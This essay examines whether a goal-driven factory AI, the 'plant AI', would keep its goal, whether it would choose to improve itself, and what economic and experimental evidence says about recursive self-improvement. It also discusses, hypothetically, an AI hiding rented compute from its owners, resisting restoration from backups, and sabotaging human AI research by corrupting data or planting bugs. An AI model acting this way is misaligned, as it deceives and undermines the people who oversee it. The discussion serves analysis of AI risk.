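The philosopher Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that "maximise paperclips" is a vague instruction. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world with no paper left. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is.

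It is puzzling how an AI could learn a new final goal, because learning usually needs a standard of correctness. If the plant AI revises its final goal because the old one failed by some standard, that standard looks like the real final goal. If it had no such standard, the change was arbitrary and it didn't learn anything. Petersen's answer is that the plant AI would look for the version of its goal that coheres best with its other aims and all its beliefs. He thinks people do much the same when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value warm company over money.

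The relevant facts for the plant AI would include that its owners gave it its goal because they wanted clips that could hold paper together. If only useful clips count, the plant AI needs a world with paper and people in it, which makes it much less dangerous. Petersen adds that the owners' goals are connected to other people's, and that there is no clear point at which the plant AI should stop taking goals into account. He thinks trying to reconcile all these goals would amount to ethical reasoning, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

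The argument that the plant AI would come to make useful paperclips is more convincing than the argument that it would become ethical. The AI could treat its owners' intentions as evidence about what "paperclip" means without adopting their other aims, much as a translator can work out what an author meant without agreeing. Coherence may not be enough for ethics. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks as much suffering as possible. He also makes an exception for simple goals that someone can specify exactly, such as the number of objects of a certain alloy, shape and size. If such a goal were enough to drive a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". Raising the count on a factory's production counter comes fairly close to such a goal.

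Petersen also pictures a system learning its goal by reasoning, but a system trained by reward can pick up a goal without reasoning about it. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) describes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, an AI learned to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and training rewarded the AI only for opening chests. Keys were always scarcer than chests during training, so collecting every key was a good habit. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Human evolution is a much larger example, since natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who care about food and sex.

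Similar training could leave the plant AI with a goal that nobody chose. In Salib's version, a system that earns its rewards by bending wire into clips might come to value bending for its own sake, and would then object to a machine that casts clips in a mould. The goal-preservation argument would still apply, but to a goal its owners didn't write. The experiment shows that a learned goal can differ from the rewarded one, but it used a simple game-playing agent, so it leaves open how firmly a modern language model holds any goal.

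Goertzel doubts that the most capable minds would have a fixed final goal. He thinks Bostrom's worries apply to one way of building AI, in which a system maximises a reward. He prefers a picture that David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas call "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind keeps reorganising itself as it interacts with a changing environment and may outgrow its earlier aims. Such an AI could absorb human values from the people it lived among, though Goertzel grants that it could also learn the wrong lessons.

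Goertzel thinks that a freely self-modifying AI would probably lose its original goals. If he is right, the plant AI would probably not stay devoted to clips, but it might not stay devoted to its owners' welfare either, since the same process could change any original goal. He disagrees with Bostrom about what happens next, because he sees no good reason to think that the result would probably be human extinction. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less hopeful. Some people grow kinder as they learn more about themselves, but a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined won't necessarily become kinder.

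### The plant AI's own alignment problem

If the plant AI wants to preserve its goal, self-improvement is risky, because each better version it builds might have a different goal. A more capable system that doesn't care about clips would be as dangerous to the plant AI as the plant AI is to its owners. Salib concludes that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to.

Salib considers several ways the plant AI might try to avoid the problem. It could build a stronger system to collect steel for it, but that system might start dismantling the plant AI's computers for their metal. It could give the new system a copy of its own goal, but if that goal is "maximise the clips that I make", the two become rivals, because each counts only its own clips. Salib expects goals to take this self-centred form because training has to reward a system for what it does itself. The two systems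 could instead share a target that counts every clip, whoever makes it. But the new system would still have to learn from that target, and might end up valuing casting clips when the old one valued bending them. To rule this out, the plant AI would have to find its own goal among billions of numerical parameters and check it against the successor's, a problem human researchers haven't solved either.

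The outcome then depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that a successor might not share its goals, and ensuring that the successor does share them. An AI that recognises the danger before it can improve itself would wait until it could do so safely. One that first learns to improve itself would start, then stop once it recognised the danger. An AI that could already pass on its goals would have no reason to pause. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and passing on goals the hardest, partly because most people can follow the argument for AI risk while nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

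One reply is that the AI might solve the alignment problem, but only for the goal of making clips, which wouldn't help people. Salib answers that if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. But people who know how to give a system a goal may still choose a bad one, as the plant AI's owners did when they chose clips.

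Whether the plant AI would wait also depends on how much it stands to gain. Suppose its present version will make 1 billion clips, and a successor would make 10 billion if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor yields more clips on average if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. If the successor were only 20% better, the chance would have to be above 83%. A true maximiser would accept a very risky successor if the improvement were large enough. It would accept even worse odds if its owners were about to replace it. A 50% chance of being scrapped before it made any clips would lower the 10% threshold to 5%. An AI with a quota would be more cautious. If it were already 99% sure of filling its order, it would gain nothing from a successor with only a 95% chance of sharing its goal.

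The plant AI could also improve in ways that hardly touch its goals, such as adding faster chips and more memory, which leave its software unchanged. Salib accepts that this would be fairly low-risk, but thinks the improvement would be limited and that people would be more likely to notice if the AI had to build something like a chip factory. The plant AI in the story only rents computing time, which is much easier to hide. It could also change its software in small steps, testing each version before handing over control.

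Small risks add up over many steps, however. Suppose each step makes the plant AI 20% more productive and carries a 1% chance of permanently changing its goal. Each step is worth taking on average, because 1.2 × 0.99 is about 1.19. After 50 steps, the system would be about 9,100 times as productive, with a 61% chance of still having the goal of making clips. In the other 39% of cases, it would be extremely capable and have a goal that neither the owners nor the original plant AI had chosen. Backups of earlier versions would help only if something restored them, and a system whose goal had changed would have a strong reason to prevent that.

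Salib's argument also doesn't apply to a system without a stable goal, because it would have nothing to protect from its successor. Goertzel suggests that such systems might have an advantage, because they could design the most powerful successor they could without checking that it shared their goals. In that case, the AIs that improved fastest would be the least likely to keep a trivial goal. This would make the paperclip ending less likely without making self-improvement slower.

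And the AI may not get to decide. A commenter in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively ...*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that once models can do the work of self-improvement, their makers will have them do it, and that in some ways this has already started. Salib warns that people could push AI past human level themselves, and suggests that AIs might try to stop them by corrupting their data or putting bugs in their code. Without such sabotage, the plant AI's reluctance would matter little if its owners could buy and install a better version.

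## How self-improvement could compound, and what could stall it

In the story, each new version of the plant AI is better at rewriting software than the last, so the revisions come faster and faster. This is the third of the seven claims, and it could be false even if every revision worked. Suppose the plant AI takes 30 days to make itself 10% better at programming. The next 10% takes about 27 days if it is no harder to find, but about 33 days if it is 20% harder. In the second case, the revisions slow down even though the plant AI keeps improving. So the claim depends on whether the AI's skill grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining work. Nobody has measured this for factory software, but economists have begun to measure it for AI research.

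### The condition for acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find new ones. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable with the same compute, and those systems speed up the search for better algorithms. The relevant capability is skill at AI research, which could improve much faster than other skills. The acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same.

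The strength of each link in a loop is its elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1%. If algorithms that are 1% better make AI 0.8% more capable, the elasticity is 0.8. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives that loop's strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives the total. Progress accelerates by itself only if the total is above 1.

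An example shows why the boundary is at 1. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is 100 and rises by 10 a month, a growth rate of 10%. If efficiency were 1% higher, at 101, and the monthly gain were also 1% higher, at 10.1, the growth rate would still be 10%. If the gain were 2% higher instead, the growth rate would rise and keep rising each round. If the gain were only 0.5% higher, the growth rate would fall and keep falling. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first loop on its own is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress in them has required more and more research.

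Under this condition, fully automating AI research would not guarantee the explosion that Good predicted. Full automation would take people out of the second loop, but it wouldn't determine how strong the loop is. If the total were 0.8, the machines would keep improving their successors without human help, but each round would add proportionally less than the one before.

The total can also fall after it has risen above 1. Suppose training an AI system has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI researchers can improve only the second. If they cut that step's compute to a tenth, training would still need 55% of the original compute. Eliminating the step would only reduce this to 50%. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Similarly, software that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can only get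 twice as fast.

To see where AI research stands now, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They set the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. They set the third at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To keep up the pace for another year, research effort would have to triple again. A seven-point gain would have roughly that effect if each point raised research productivity by 15%, so the threshold is 15% per point.

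Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, and 9% per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. At that rate, a gain of seven points would less than double research effort, so progress would slow unless the company kept adding people and chips.

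Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. But the 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was growing, so the latest models probably add more per point. The threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%, if algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, instead of threefold. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calibration puts AI research near the threshold, but is too uncertain to show which side it is on.

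### Doubling times

The return to research, written r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. It's easiest to interpret once research is fully automated, when doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose that research labour grows in proportion to efficiency in this way, and that researchers lose no productivity by working in parallel. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2<sup>(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the next ones take the times shown below.

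| r | Work, relative to the last doubling | Time, relative to the last doubling | First five doublings, in months | Total, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8, 13.1 | 39.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5 | 16.1 |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 4, 2.9, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 | 11.5 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. It reaches that point only about five months sooner if r is 1.9 than if r is 1.2, but the gap widens later. Progress becomes ten times as fast as it was at the start after about seven doublings and 13 months if r is 1.9, but only after about 20 doublings and 33 months if r is 1.2. In the slower case, the software would by then be a million times as efficient, and nobody knows whether improvements on that scale are possible.

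At any constant r above 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, about 14 months at r = 1.9. Some economists use "intelligence explosion" in this sense. Such an explosion can't literally happen, because computation has physical limits, so r must eventually fall below 1.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years.

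Those estimates are uncertain. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields include values below 1, at which progress would fade, and one extends down to 0.38. The projection also uses averages that imply doubling the number of researchers makes discovery about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume a factor of 2 at most, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With a factor of 2 and the same r, reaching the tenfold pace would take nearly two years, not much later than projected.

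A more serious problem is that the data come from years when compute grew very quickly. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on larger machines. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues also list reasons r could be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers in a field by how many people published papers in it, which could bias the result either way.

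### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns are one of the philosopher David Thorstad's main objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He points to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace took roughly 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that if good ideas keep getting harder to find, a self-improving AI's progress should slow, and that people who predict an intelligence explosion need to give a strong reason to think otherwise.

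The figures for chips don't prove him right, because returns can diminish for decades and still be high enough for an intelligence explosion. Effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That is around five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, far above the level at which progress would fade if chips could do the research. But returns may be lower for AI software than for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates that include a central value of 0.83 for computer chess.

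Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in inputs has often produced only linear gains in performance. The Epoch index shows a similar pattern, rising by a roughly constant amount each time compute grows by the same factor. However, a linear rise in scores could still produce exponential growth in research. The feedback loop depends on how much extra research each point makes possible, which is what the 15% threshold tests.

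One small experiment in automated AI research showed diminishing returns. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who now works for Anthropic, had cut the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours. In March 2026 he handed the job to an AI agent. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that the agent cut the time to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days and to 1 hour 39 minutes after five more. It saved about six minutes a day at first and less than two afterwards. The agent found improvements that Karpathy had missed but quickly used up the easy ones, though a stronger agent might have found more.

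Yudkowsky argued for much higher returns to intelligence in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a similar design, yet only humans built a civilisation. He also argued that an AI could rewrite the system it thinks with, which scientists have never managed to do with their own brains. He expected that a single project might pass some threshold and very quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

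Hanson's main objection was that progress comes from many small innovations, which different people make in different places and which spread through copying and trade. He therefore argued that no single system in a basement could outdo everyone else combined, and that any acceleration would spread across much of the economy. He objected less to the speed, since he had himself suggested that a machine economy could double in size within weeks or months.

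*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) supports part of Hanson's picture. In the paper, progress amplifies itself when a gain in AI research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads, in the next cycle, to a gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.4 times as large at the other, which copies it. Neither laboratory would accelerate alone, since 0.7 is below 1, but together they would, because each gain leads to 1.1 times as much in total. The industry could therefore cross the threshold for self-amplifying progress while every company in it correctly reported being below that threshold.

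But copying takes time, which gives Yudkowsky's concern some force. A company four months ahead of its competitors today has a modest lead. If progress became ten times as fast and copying did not speed up, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

### Compute for experiments

A fully automated laboratory could have the equivalent of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. AI agents have used around 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a human researcher up to one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than current ones. However, the automated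 researchers would also need chips to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. Compute and labour are substitutes if researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by designing better tests and learning more from small ones. They are complements if every idea eventually needs a large test, in which case adding researchers without adding compute soon achieves very little. A software-only explosion would then require algorithms to improve so easily that a fixed human staff could set it off unaided, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

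Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so the amount each firm bought per employee suggests how easily compute and labor can replace each other. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, where values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. Using raw compute, they estimated it at 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion look possible. They then counted how many experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so fast that such experiments became more expensive relative to wages. This estimate was −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which makes an explosion look very unlikely.

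So the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the biggest models. Better algorithms alone don't remove the problem, because they make compute go further by the same proportion for experiments and for full-scale training. Better ways to predict large-scale results from small tests would help more. Human researchers can already make such predictions to some extent, and AI systems doing research might learn to make better ones, but a technique that works in a small model can fail in a large one.

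The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one per firm per year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed throughout that firms spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training compute differently. The exact ratio would matter little if it had stayed constant for ten years, but nobody has shown that it did, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

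Companies also need chips for their customers. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says consumer demand could slow AI-driven research because data centres have limited capacity, Hindustan Times reports. Paying customers also finance new chips, so demand could loosen the limit in the longer run, but those chips take years of construction and manufacturing, while software can change in days.

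### Data and tasks that resist automation

An automated laboratory could also run short of training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this with reinforcement learning, because a program can check the model's answers. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster, but it suits biology less, because a laboratory has to grow cells to check a result.

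The need for data is therefore a weaker objection to faster progress in AI research than to faster progress in other fields, though it could still slow AI research. Cunningham and colleagues mention researcher Beren Millidge's view that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Some improvements in data, such as filtering bad text out of a training set, may help only once. Better practice environments for AI agents could be a more lasting source of progress, and AI systems could help design them.

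Some jobs in AI research may take longer to automate than others. An AI may soon write all of a laboratory's code but still be unable to negotiate for scientific papers that nobody has digitised. If every project needs both kinds of work, people become the bottleneck. In the extreme case, more of one kind of work can't make up for less of the other. If humans must still do a tenth of the work, the laboratory can then produce at most ten times its original output, however fast the machines are.

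Tadepalli's paper of October 2026 includes this limit in a model of AI research. Capability means the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency means how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only capability improves, the AI can do more kinds of work, but the same compute has to be divided among them. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 people and enough compute for 9,000 equivalent AI researchers can never get more than the work of 10,000 researchers, even if the AI can do every task.

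Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45 and the returns to efficiency at 1.07, and both must exceed 1. The capability figure draws on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. On Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. It is a considerable extrapolation to assume that the longest research projects follow the same pattern as METR's software and research tasks. The efficiency figure is close enough to 1 that small errors would change the conclusion.

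Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli says that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past rather than current AI development. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. On this account, how efficiently machines can do the parts of AI research they have already learned matters more than when they will be able to do all of it, which is the focus of many discussions.

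In the model, an explosion is also possible without full automation. The human share of the work never reaches zero, but progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks quickly enough. Full automation is therefore not strictly necessary for an explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues show that it isn't sufficient either. However, Tadepalli leaves out compute for training and experiments, so the model doesn't cover the limit that Whitfill and Wu examined. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, progress could stall even if both conditions hold.

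### Long training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with the projection of a year's progress in five weeks. In the table above, every doubling after the first also takes less than three months if r is 1.9. Even if an AI could design its successor in an afternoon, the successor would have to finish training before it could help with the next one.

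In Burtsev's analysis, this limit depends on the length of a development cycle and how much each cycle amplifies a gain in research ability. If each gain leads to another 1.5 times as large after a six-month cycle, more researchers and compute can bring the amplification closer to a factor of 1.5 every six months, but never above it. Going faster requires a shorter cycle or more amplification per cycle. With a three-month cycle and the same amplification per cycle, the limit would be a factor of 2.25 every six months.

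Laboratories have some ways to shorten training runs. They can keep improving a model after its initial training instead of starting again, and they can find methods that reach the same ability with less training. Improvements that let an existing model run with less computation take effect almost immediately. Chan and colleagues are unsure how far these workarounds can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion. Long training runs seem more likely to limit how fast AI progress accelerates than to prevent the acceleration.

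### How far AI research is automated now

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. It also says that Claude led 26% of its model research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. According to Mint, "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

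The share of code that AI writes can exaggerate how much of the work it does without people. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes went through with little human involvement, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on a Chinese business site. People still had to review, correct or redirect nearly all the rest.

OpenAI's figures are more useful because they show where its agents fail. In a report of 18 November 2026, the company estimated that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different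 tasks to delegate. Without help, the agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models.

The same report covers who came up with the main ideas behind recent models. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some initial-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that the agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking, although one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

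Mint reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks AI has helped write the code for its successors for years, and that attempts to have models improve other models have brought minor gains rather than creative leaps. Published experiments mostly fit that description. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) finds systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. None of them yet shows self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

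Inside the leading companies, however, progress does seem to have sped up. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's confidential research and unreleased models, and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year, but concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training without people.

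Outsiders can't fully check this. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful. The stated reason was that the details might help competitors.

Even if METR is right, faster progress with a lot of help from AI is not yet self-sustaining acceleration, which has to continue without growth in outside inputs. Those inputs have been growing very fast. The average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day in October 2026, 11 times as much as in May, and used about $2,400 of computing a day at list prices. Some of that growth came from more efficient software, which is part of the feedback loop, and some came from the company giving its agents more chips, which are an outside input. To separate the two, economists would need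 to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, but the companies don't publish those figures.

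## Whether an AI that runs a factory could improve itself

The figures for AI-assisted research come from a few companies that build AI, while the plant AI belongs to a company that bends wire. In the story, the plant AI goes from running a factory to developing AI in a couple of sentences, when it finds that its own forecasts are limiting production and rewrites part of its software. This is the fourth of the seven claims, and someone who finds the other six likely could still reject the whole story because of it.

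### What self-improvement requires

To improve itself, an AI needs access to the code or model weights it will change. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold most of what the model can do. The AI also needs compute to build and try new versions, enough research skill to think of changes worth trying, a test that separates better versions from worse ones, and permission to use the better version.

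A manufacturer's AI would lack several of these. If the owners rent a model over the internet, its weights stay in the developer's data centre. The factory's own computers handle orders and machine settings, and could not train a large model. A general model might have some research skill, but a system with too little skill can make itself worse. *Dalek* (2026) describes an experiment by Zelikman and colleagues in which a program for improving other programs was given itself to improve. Its average performance rose from round to round when it ran on GPT-4, but fell on weaker models.

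The factory can test a new version of the plant AI by counting the clips it makes, but this test is slow. Suppose output varies by about 5% from day to day for reasons other than software, and a new version raises average output by 1%. The plant AI would have to run each version for about 200 days to be reasonably sure that the new one was better. A 10% improvement would show up within days, so the AI could find large gains early and then struggle to detect small ones. A computer simulation of the factory would make testing much faster, but the AI would then be improving its score in the simulation, which is another proxy for real output.

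Permission might be the easiest requirement to meet. The owners in the story asked for fewer approvals as output rose, and they may see little difference between letting the AI change a machine's speed and letting it change its own code.

How much the plant AI would need also depends on what people mean by self-improvement. The word covers at least four kinds of change.

| What the AI changes | What it needs | Whether the plant AI would have it |
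|---|---|---|
| The plant's processes | Control of the machines and a count of clips | Yes |
| The software around a fixed model | Its own code, test tasks and permission to install changes | Quite possibly |
| The model's weights | The weights or a retraining service, data and specialised chips | Only with help from the developer or a large budget |
| A successor model | Most of what an AI laboratory has | No |

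When the plant AI slows down two machines so that they jam less, the factory improves but the AI stays the same. The software around a model includes its instructions, memory, tools and rules for retrying after a failure. Improving this software can make the model much more useful without changing the model itself, whereas retraining does change it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) sets out a vision in which a model gathers or generates its own training data, selects the best of it, trains on it and checks the result, while people only start the process. Designing a successor means doing all the research and training needed to produce a new model.

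*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines self-improvement by whether a change that the system keeps also alters how it produces the next improvement. Slowing the factory's machines doesn't meet that standard, but a better tool for editing the AI's own code might.

### Skills that feed back and skills that don't

An AI could become very good at running factories without getting any better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by dividing capability into two kinds. "Narrow" capability is skill at finding better algorithms, which contributes to further AI progress. "Broad" capability is whatever raises economic output, and in this version of their model it doesn't contribute to AI progress. Running a factory counts as broad, even though scheduling machines is a narrow skill in the everyday sense.

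AI research could therefore accelerate while factory work benefits little. Suppose the feedback loop for algorithms has a strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1 at which progress speeds up by itself, but better algorithms help less and less with factory work, perhaps because nobody has collected enough data on how robots handle tangled wire. If that benefit weakens by 0.3% for every 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, the strength for factory skills is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so progress in running factories would slow down even as algorithms improved faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues call their sharp division between AI research and other work a strong simplification, since an acceleration would probably also reach other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and might later spread further.

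Conversely, the plant AI could use better schedules to double the factory's output without advancing AI research, except through the money the factory spends on computing.

Within AI research, too, a growth spurt stalls if AI speeds up only part of the work. A formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows how quickly the gains fade. Suppose training a model requires two algorithms with efficiencies A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, where efficiency is the inverse of the compute used. If the compute costs simply add up, the overall efficiency A is given by

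1/A = 1/A<sub>1</sub> + 1/A<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose both efficiencies start at 1 and AI can improve only the second.

| A<sub>2</sub> | 1/A | A | Improvement since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 times |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.82 times |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.98 times |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 2 times |

The first doubling of A<sub>2</sub> makes training a third more efficient. Raising A<sub>2</sub> from 10 to 100 is a far greater technical achievement, but makes training only 9% more efficient. However large A<sub>2</sub> gets, A can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when engineers make an existing model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures.

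### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that has improved part of its own training. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database stores the results. The system then uses the stored programs to prompt Gemini for the next round of changes.

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was a calculation that Google runs constantly when it trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve made the calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If nothing else changed, the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. These savings are valuable at Google's scale, but speeding up training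 by 1% is a much smaller achievement than designing a far more capable successor.

AlphaEvolve also depends on people to set up the search. Users must supply a starting program and, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), an evaluator that the system cannot cheat. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before AlphaEvolve reliably produced valid solutions. The plant AI in the story has no such experts and would have to decide for itself what counts as a better version.

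A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had designed a circuit for Google's next AI chips and that other companies were using it. One of them, FM Logistic, used it to improve its routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. A manufacturer could use the system in much the same way to get better routes or schedules, but the system itself would stay the same.

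### Proof and trial

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much older design for self-improvement, the Gödel machine, in 2003. This theoretical program can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will serve its goal better than carrying on as it is. A plant AI built this way would need to prove that its new scheduling code would make more clips. The proof would have to start from a formal description of the machines, the suppliers and anything else that affects output, so it would be only as reliable as that description.

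The requirement would protect the plant AI's goal from changing over a long series of upgrades, because the AI would reject any upgrade that it couldn't prove was good for clips. It would also reject many useful upgrades. In any given formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof, and proving that an upgrade will help is even harder in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an obvious-looking improvement, such as an extra testing tool, can confuse a model that isn't used to it.

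The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they are improvements. It starts with a simple coding agent built around a fixed language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent uses its past test results to propose a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. The archive keeps every version that can still edit code, including weak ones, because some of the best agents descended from versions that scored worse than their parents.

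After 80 rounds, the agents solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, they solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. They had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes to its successors, and progress soon tapered off. This difference is fairly good evidence that becoming better at programming helped the agents improve themselves.

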